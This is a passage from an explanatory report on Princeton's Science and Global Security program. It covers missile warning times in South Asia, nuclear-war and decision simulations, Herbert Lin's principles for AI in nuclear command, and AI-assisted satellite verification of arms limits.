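Mian and colleagues asked whether early warning could work at all in South Asia, where the missiles have much less distance to cover. For short ranges, they derive a simple formula for the time a missile spends coasting after its engine stops, if it flies on the path that needs the least speed:

T = 2R√θ / V

Here R is the Earth's radius (6,370 kilometers), V is the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity (11.18 kilometers per second), and θ is the distance to the target divided by R. The distance from Sargodha air base in Pakistan to New Delhi is 581 kilometers, so θ is 0.091 and T is about 350 seconds. Adding a minute of powered flight and another for re-entry brings the total to about eight minutes. Because time grows with the square root of distance, a missile on this route travels about 7 percent of the distance of an American or Soviet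 missile but takes roughly a quarter of the time.

| Launch site | Target | Distance (km) | Flight time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargodha, Pakistan | New Delhi | 581 | 8 |
| Agra, India | Lahore | 608 | 8 |
| Agra, India | Karachi | 1,128 | 10 |
| Sargodha, Pakistan | Mumbai | 1,470 | 11 |
| Near Karachi, Pakistan | Thiruvananthapuram | 2,000 | 13 |

An attacker could shorten these times by firing a longer-range missile on a flatter path. In the paper's computer calculation, which includes air resistance, such a missile climbs to only 54 kilometers and covers 611 kilometers in 312 seconds.

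They then worked out how much of those five minutes a defender could use. India had bought the Green Pine radar from Israel. Placed at Ambala, 437 kilometers from Sargodha, such a radar would first detect the missile after about 87 seconds, when it rose above the radar's horizon. Tracking it long enough to establish its course would take about 20 more seconds. That would leave about 200 seconds for everything else, and NORAD allows 180 seconds for its assessment alone. A satellite could detect the launch only half a minute to a minute sooner than the radar, because clouds would hide the exhaust at first.

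The paper concludes that the warning would at best leave time to confirm that the signal was real. Leaders would have no time to consult, so any response would have to be automatic. Combining an automatic response with launch on warning would create a significant risk of accidental war. In the newspaper article *When early warning is no warning*, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2004) proposed that India and Pakistan agree not to build early-warning systems. A reader had objected that without one India would be "taken unawares." They replied that even using the warning to fire interceptors would be dangerous, because the other side might mistake the interceptors for a nuclear attack.

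The calculation is the easiest part of this research to check, and its result has held up. It relies on guesses about some of the radar's characteristics, but better equipment could not lengthen the missile's flight. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risk, puts the flight time at about seven minutes for a newer Pakistani missile to reach New Delhi and less than six for an Indian one to reach Islamabad. A flatter path would shorten these times. The calculation cannot establish whether either government would adopt launch on warning.

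Recent incidents involved other missiles but put people under similar pressure. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile that came down in Pakistan, more than 100 kilometers from the border, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*. During the fighting of 2025, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile hit Pakistan's Nur Khan air base. Rana Sanaullah, an aide to Pakistan's prime minister, said the country had "30-45 seconds" to judge whether it carried a nuclear warhead, according to the Northeast Herald's *Pakistan had 30-45 seconds to respond*. As a politician, Sanaullah had reasons to dramatize the moment. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons in either case.

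### Plan A

SGS's best-known work on what could follow a launch is *Plan A*, a four-minute video that began as part of a 2017 exhibition at Princeton and reached the public in 2019. Alex Wellerstein, Tamara Patton, Kütt and Glaser developed the simulation, with help from Blair, Weiner and Mian. They assembled public data on deployed weapons, their explosive power and their possible targets, estimated which weapons each side would fire, at which targets and in what order, and calculated casualties with NUKEMAP, Wellerstein's online model of nuclear explosions. Glaser (2022) sets out the stages in *Plan A*.

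| Stage | What each side does | Immediate casualties, dead and injured |
|---|---|---|
| Warning shots | During a conventional war, Russia fires one nuclear weapon from near Kaliningrad to halt a NATO advance; NATO replies with one air strike | No separate figure |
| Tactical | Russia sends 300 warheads against NATO bases and troops; NATO responds with about 180 | 2.6 million over several hours |
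| Attack on nuclear forces | NATO fires 600 warheads at Russian nuclear forces; Russia launches on warning from silos, road vehicles and submarines | 3.4 million in 45 minutes |
| Attack on cities | Each side hits the other's 30 most populated cities and economic centers with 5 to 10 warheads apiece | 85.3 million in 45 minutes |

The total is 91.5 million casualties, of whom 34.1 million die. The *Plan A* page of Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security reports this as "more than 90 million people dead and injured." About 93 percent of the casualties come from the last stage, so the total depends almost entirely on the assumption that both sides go on to attack cities. If the war stopped one stage earlier, there would be about 6 million casualties.

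Glaser told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the simulation is meant to explain how a conventional war could become a global nuclear one, and that it is neither a forecast nor the most likely outcome. It assigns no probability to any step. Glaser's slides quote General John Hyten, who then led Strategic Command, on its annual exercise: "It ends the same way every time." The quote is some evidence that military planners expect escalation, but an exercise designed to practice nuclear war will tend to include one.

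The casualty figures leave out fallout and all long-term effects, such as hunger after the collapse of farming and trade. These omissions could be very large. An NRDC study, which Glaser also cites, estimated that striking just one Russian missile field, at Kozelsk, roughly 150 miles from Moscow, would kill several million people, which is comparable to Plan A's count for the entire exchange against nuclear forces. The simulation may also understate the damage to Moscow, on which it uses at most ten warheads in the city stage. Blair and two co-authors wrote in 2018 that American war plans contained 100 aimpoints in the greater Moscow area, and von Hippel believes almost all were leaders' headquarters and the transmitters they would use.

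Other work is meant to cover the missing effects. Philippe has modeled where the wind would carry fallout from an attack on American missile silos. He also sits on a United Nations panel that is to study the effects of nuclear war from the local to the global scale.

### The Nuclear Biscuit

Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation to study how people make decisions during the minutes that Blair described. Both are visiting researchers at SGS. They named the simulation the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's launch codes. Global Zero, the disarmament campaign that Blair founded, supported the project.

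Borger tried it for the *Guardian* in December 2021. The volunteer sits in the Oval Office until a siren sounds and an officer leads the way to an underground situation room. Sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, probably aimed at American ICBM silos, and officials expect 2 million American deaths. The volunteer has less than 15 minutes before the silos are lost. The national security adviser is stuck in traffic and later recalls something in the daily briefing about a cyberattack on the warning network. The military aide presents three options for striking Russia, with estimated deaths of 5–15 million, 10–25 million and 30–45 million. Borger rejected all three and ordered an attack only if missiles landed and confirmed the warning.

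According to SGS, Weiner and Kütt conducted one experiment and "two controlled observations" with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington from September to December 2021. In April 2025 they deposited transcripts of participants' actions and follow-up interviews in a public data archive, with release set for December 1, 2025. The archive's description, *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), does not include the number of participants or the experimental conditions. They have not published a full analysis, though SGS had expected results in 2024.

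Kütt told Borger in 2021 that "most people picked an escalatory option and only very few decided not to respond." Riles said in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast episode with Weiner, that two-thirds of participants launch nuclear weapons. Nobody has published the share choosing each option. The two-thirds figure is also hard to interpret without a sample size. Its margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way with 30 participants, and about 5 with 300.

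In a summary for an SGS seminar, Weiner and Kütt wrote that the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide as rationally as American policy assumes. A high launch rate alone cannot justify that doubt, because someone who believes in deterrence might retaliate after careful thought. The interviews could be better evidence. Weiner told Borger that some people seemed to choose an option just because they wanted the experience to end.

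The choices offered probably mattered as well. In a separate survey experiment, Weiner found that more people declined to launch when the choices included an explicit "don't launch," as Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reported in August 2025. Many who switched had previously picked the strike with the fewest deaths. That study was still a manuscript in early 2026, according to *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* (Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente). In a larger, published study, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Peterson and colleagues found a related effect. They asked 2,957 American adults about using a nuclear weapon to end a war with Iran. Some who opposed a strike that would kill thousands of civilians accepted it as the lesser evil when it was offered beside one that would kill millions. This survey measures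 the effect of the choices more reliably than the headset study does, but its respondents were under much less pressure because they answered online, without a siren or a countdown, about a war that the United States was expected to win.

Tests with volunteers in a headset can show where a procedure confuses people, what information they ask for and whether they think to question the options, but not how likely a president is to launch. The volunteers know that nobody will die, and they have not spent years in politics or come to know the advisers on the screen. The designers may also have influenced their decisions by including sirens, interruptions and an aide who asks how the president could face the country after failing to respond. The volunteers' inexperience with the procedure is less of a problem, because Weiner and Kütt found no evidence that any president except Carter had taken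 part in a realistic drill.

Even professionals may answer differently depending on who is listening. When Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel visited Strategic Command in the late 1990s, Feiveson asked a former submarine commander whether he would have launched on orders. He said he would first have put up an antenna to check whether baseball games were still on. The next morning the commanding general had him stand at attention and asked him again. Von Hippel recalled him answering, "I would launch, yes sir!"

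## AI in nuclear command, early warning and inspection

Most of the AI work that SGS has announced is teaching, hosting or research still in progress. Its notice for a planned summer school, *Princeton Summer School on Science and Global Security* (2020), already listed machine learning among the technologies that might affect arms racing and disarmament. The program's *News & Announcements* includes a fall 2025 course, "Science and Global Security: From Nuclear Weapons to Artificial General Intelligence." Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The 2026 Princeton School spent a week on dual-use technologies with 18 participants from 10 countries. The main finished research is a 2025 report on inspecting nuclear forces by satellite, in which AI has a supporting role.

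SGS is conducting a larger study of emerging technologies with a two-year, $500,000 grant that the Carnegie Corporation awarded in 2025. Its partners include researchers in Hamburg, Wisconsin and Stockholm and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' announcement, *Program on Science and Global Security Secures $500K Grant*, describes the planned work and reports no results. In it, Mian warns against "technological determinism," the belief that technology alone decides strategic outcomes. Glaser sees "little evidence so far for actual changes in existing nuclear strategies" because of new technology. His observation does not rule out the risks that other experts describe, because a state could add AI to its warning software without changing its strategy.

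### Herbert Lin's five principles

The fullest argument about AI in nuclear command at an SGS event came from a guest, Herbert Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford. He gave the program's Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture on October 9, 2025. According to the event notice, Princeton University's *Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture* (2025), sponsorship does not mean the university endorses a speaker's views. Lin had published the five principles earlier that year in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). Several of the lecture's slides reappear in Lin (2025), *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for Pugwash, an international organization of scientists concerned with disarmament.

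Lin places the difficult cases between two extremes. Using AI to spell-check emails at Strategic Command is harmless, and giving ChatGPT the launch codes is a terrible idea that nobody seriously proposes.

Lin's first principle is that humans remain the most important part of nuclear command. A promise to keep a "human in the loop" does not guarantee this. Lin imagines software that handles every step from the raw satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation for the president. The president still decides, as promised, but knows only what the software reports. People also tend to defer to computers, a habit called automation bias. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control," which also lack a firm definition but direct attention to what the humans are supposed to do.

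The second principle is that AI's risks depend on a country's forces and plans. A mistaken warning is most dangerous to a country that plans to launch before an attack lands. Giving up vulnerable missile silos would reduce that danger whatever software the country used, though Lin takes no position on whether the United States should give them up.

AI outside nuclear command can also affect nuclear risk. Lin's example is Aegis, a highly automated American naval system that directs missile-defense interceptors. Lockheed Martin is integrating AI into it. In February 2008 the Navy used one of these interceptors, the SM-3, against a satellite, after changing its software and adding instruments. If a Chinese early-warning satellite detected an AI-supported SM-3 launch, China might therefore mistake it for an attack on its satellites, and its leaders might fear that the United States was trying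 to blind them before a larger attack. According to Lin, the United States has not promised to keep a human in the loop for anti-satellite weapons. The scenario is hypothetical, and a launch ordered by a person could cause the same confusion, so AI would add to the danger mainly if it led the Navy to fire sooner or more often.

Third, Lin thinks that states are unlikely to agree on verifiable limits to AI in nuclear command. A missile silo is visible by satellite, but an inspector cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it runs, and a determined government could disguise that code. Lin is more hopeful about indirect measures. Bans on anti-satellite weapons, on weapons fired from space at the ground, and on submarine-launched missiles that fly low, fast paths could give leaders more time and so reduce the pressure to automate.

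The fourth principle is that each state can still limit the risks of its own AI. Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky and applies them to the five functions of nuclear command. These include force management (maintaining and staffing the weapons), situation monitoring (which includes early warning), and force direction (passing on and carrying out orders).

| Condition that lowers the risk | Force management | Situation monitoring | Planning | Decision-making | Force direction |
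|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stakes are fairly low | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Businesses do something similar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with reservations | Yes |
| A person has time to review the output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Facts exist to check the output against | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| The system can work without the AI | Yes | Depends | Sometimes | No | No |
| Safeguards can limit the worst failures | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | No |
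| Lin's total | 6 | About 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

By this measure, the safest uses are in force management and planning, such as predicting when a part will fail or choosing targets long before a war. Lin calls the table a "strawman," a draft for others to criticize. Early warning, for one, looks riskier than its column suggests, because NORAD has three minutes to judge a missile warning, while analysts who monitor foreign bases may have days to review what the software finds.

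Lin's last principle is that AI could strengthen human control. The US military continuously screens people who work with nuclear weapons for problems such as debt, drug use and security violations. AI could go through the large volume of records and flag cases for a person to review. It could also help identify people at entrances, for example by how they walk.

### Why rare attacks make warning hard

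Even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose one alert in 10,000 is real, and a detector classifies both real and false alerts correctly 99 percent of the time. Out of 10,000 alerts, it will probably flag the one real attack, but it will also flag 1 percent of the 9,999 false alerts, or about 100. Only about 1 percent of its alarms are therefore real.

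To raise that figure to 50 percent, the detector would have to be right about 99.99 percent of the time. That would be hard to confirm because the thousands of American warnings from 1977 to 1984 were all false, so engineers have many false alerts to learn from but no real ones.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. If war seemed close and one alert in 100 was real, half of the original detector's alarms would be real. To account for this, software needs an estimate of how likely an attack is as well as sensor data, but Lin doubts that AI will give anyone much more confidence about an adversary's intentions.

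Additional detectors help a lot if their errors are unrelated. In the invented example, an alarm raised by two such detectors is real about half the time, and one raised by three is real 99 percent of the time. A shared fault removes this benefit. Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the training tape of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies all the data an attack would. This assumes that the AI receives the same corrupted data as everyone else. If it also had a direct link to the satellite ground stations, it might notice that they had reported nothing, much as NORAD's staff could in 1980. The protection would then come from a separate source of information, which people can also consult.

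The same problem limits a proposal in Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). They suggest having several different AI models vote on whether a warning is real, so that one model's mistake does not decide the result. But they say developers would need synthetic data, meaning records of invented attacks. If all the models were trained on the same unrealistic attacks, they could all make the same mistake.

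### Whether AI would give leaders more time

The case for AI in early warning is that it could find patterns in sensor data faster and more thoroughly than people can. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London policy institute Chatham House, Messmer (2025) argues that this could give leaders more time to decide and to defuse a crisis. Many of the experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed also expected better sensors and analysis to reduce false warnings.

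AI could save only a little time during an attack by long-range missiles. If software did NORAD's three-minute assessment instantly, the American president would have about 13 minutes to decide instead of 10. Lin counts warning among the areas where AI offers only marginal benefits, because physics limits what sensors can do. Three extra minutes could still matter, but advisers might use them trying to work out why the software reached its conclusion.

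Messmer recognizes this difficulty. Neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, do not follow rules that an operator can trace. They also need a lot of data, and the world has had few nuclear crises. A network trained on other kinds of crisis might miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm in 1983 partly for reasons that did not come from the sensors, namely that five missiles seemed too few for an American attack and that the warning system was new.

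Shaw and colleagues suggest that human control may be "necessary but insufficient" because someone could corrupt the information that the person in charge relies on. Their interviewees worried that an enemy could feed false data into warning systems or fake the voice of a trusted adviser, perhaps to provoke a mistaken retaliation or to make a president doubt the warning of a real attack. One interviewee expected AI-written briefings to cause trouble even without an enemy, because a president might assume that such polished documents reflected careful human judgment. Shaw and colleagues drew on 32 interviews and do not claim a consensus. Their study is a good guide to what specialists fear, but it cannot show how likely any of these attacks is to work.

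AI could also influence a decision without the leader knowing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) points to intelligence, surveillance and conventional weapons systems that are formally separate from nuclear command but supply information to it. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many others connect to them. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

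In a September 2025 article, Shanahan said he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. The article also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, telling the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to humans. Strategic Command may be closer to putting AI into nuclear command than Shanahan suggests, depending on which decisions Cotton meant.

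AI could become very good at analyzing genuine sensor data and still fail to detect convincing fake data. It would be safest used alongside existing checks, such as the telephone call from NORAD to a ground station. The danger would grow if a military dropped those checks because the software seemed reliable.

### What the United States and China have promised

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons," in the Chinese wording that Lin quotes. The statement is nonbinding and covers only the decision itself. In a broader 2022 commitment, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. That could include judging a warning, though Lin considers even this commitment unclear.

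Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the list of results from the September 2026 summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The list does not mention human control of nuclear weapons.

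Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). China's account did call for keeping AI "always under human control," Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

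Bessent's version extends beyond the 2024 statement to all major military operations, but it requires less, because a president who approves a machine's recommendation without any independent information is still "involved." The 2024 statement is the more specific promise on nuclear weapons, although neither includes any means of verification.

### Inspection by satellite

AI may be more useful for checking how many weapons a country has. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian deployed long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 and could not be extended again. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 and opposes intrusive inspections. *Inspections without Inspectors* (2025), by Igor Morić of SGS and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an interim agreement that relies on satellites.

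Under the plan, the United States and Russia would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data and avoid interfering with each other's satellites. One country could also select a missile silo and a time, and the other would open the silo door as a satellite passed overhead. Markings on bombers and mobile launchers would make them easier to count. To count warheads, the two sides could either assign a fixed number to each type of missile, as New START did for bombers, or uncover the tops of the missiles during a satellite pass. A photograph could not distinguish a real warhead from a decoy, but it would set an upper limit on the number of warheads. Zero-knowledge verification could test whether a warhead was real, but it requires equipment beside the warhead.

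AI would handle much of the routine counting. Radar satellites can photograph an air base at night or through clouds. Morić and Korda demonstrate software that compares radar images of Russia's Dyagilevo air base from 2020, detects which aircraft have moved, and counts and classifies the airplanes and helicopters. This is a fairly safe use of AI by Lin's conditions, because an analyst has time to look at the same image and a wrong count is unlikely to start a war within minutes.

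There is good evidence that satellites can detect a large buildup. Digging one Minuteman silo produced about 1,100 cubic meters of earth. Independent analysts found hundreds of new silos in China over two months in 2021. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US State Department still had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits.

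Smaller violations would be harder to catch. In one commercial image of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda cannot tell whether five bumps are loaded missile canisters or protective seals. Government satellites have sharper cameras, but a country that relied on them might have to reveal secret capabilities to prove a violation in public. Morić and Korda acknowledge that their system would at first be less likely than on-site inspection to detect cheating, but they add that inspections rarely uncover violations directly and that a refusal to cooperate is a better warning sign.

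Some critics considered New START too weak even with inspectors. In *Verification After the New START Treaty*, Smith (2020) argued that it had given up important limits from the original START treaty and that this caused major shortcomings in verification. Someone who accepts that view would probably find a satellite-only agreement worse. But there are currently no agreed limits or inspections, so the proposal would be an improvement if both countries cooperated.

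Countries' cooperation is the main uncertainty, because information that helps an inspector can also help an attacker. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck five Russian air bases and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers, according to Shaw and colleagues. Russia may now be less willing to display its bombers in the open. Mobile launchers raise a similar problem, since they survive by being hard to find. Shanahan warns that AI able to track them reliably could make a country doubt that it could retaliate, and so increase the temptation to strike first. An agreement could limit this risk by counting launchers only at their bases, but software that recognizes them there might also help find them elsewhere.

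### Glaser on dual-use technology

Glaser discussed the wider problem of controlling such technology in a 2025 talk at the Princeton School, *Scientists, Engineers, and the Challenges of Technologies That Impact Everyone*. Nuclear technology came largely from government programs. Much of it is bulky, it is not deeply embedded in everyday life, and its civilian and military versions tend to have distinct features. By contrast, AI and robotics are spreading through society, private companies pay for much of their development, and a military system may look and work exactly like a civilian one.

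Glaser takes the framework from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. They ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into society. Control is easiest when the uses are distinct and integration is low. When the uses are hard to tell apart and integration is high, the result is a "dead zone" for cooperation. Inspectors who can't recognize a military use from outside need to look more closely, and if the technology is widely used, a closer look exposes much that is unrelated to weapons.

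AI differs from nuclear technology in degree. Civilian and military uses overlap in uranium enrichment too, but enrichment plants are few, and international inspectors can visit them and measure what goes in and out. A satellite could find a large data center without revealing what its computers were doing. This supports Lin's doubts about verifying limits on AI.

Glaser still thinks scientists can influence such technologies during development, and urges them to look for "dual-use resistant" designs. Glaser and the anthropologist Ryo Morimoto lead a Princeton project called the Asimov Box, which the university's Keller Center describes as exploring ways to prevent the misuse of robots and AI systems.
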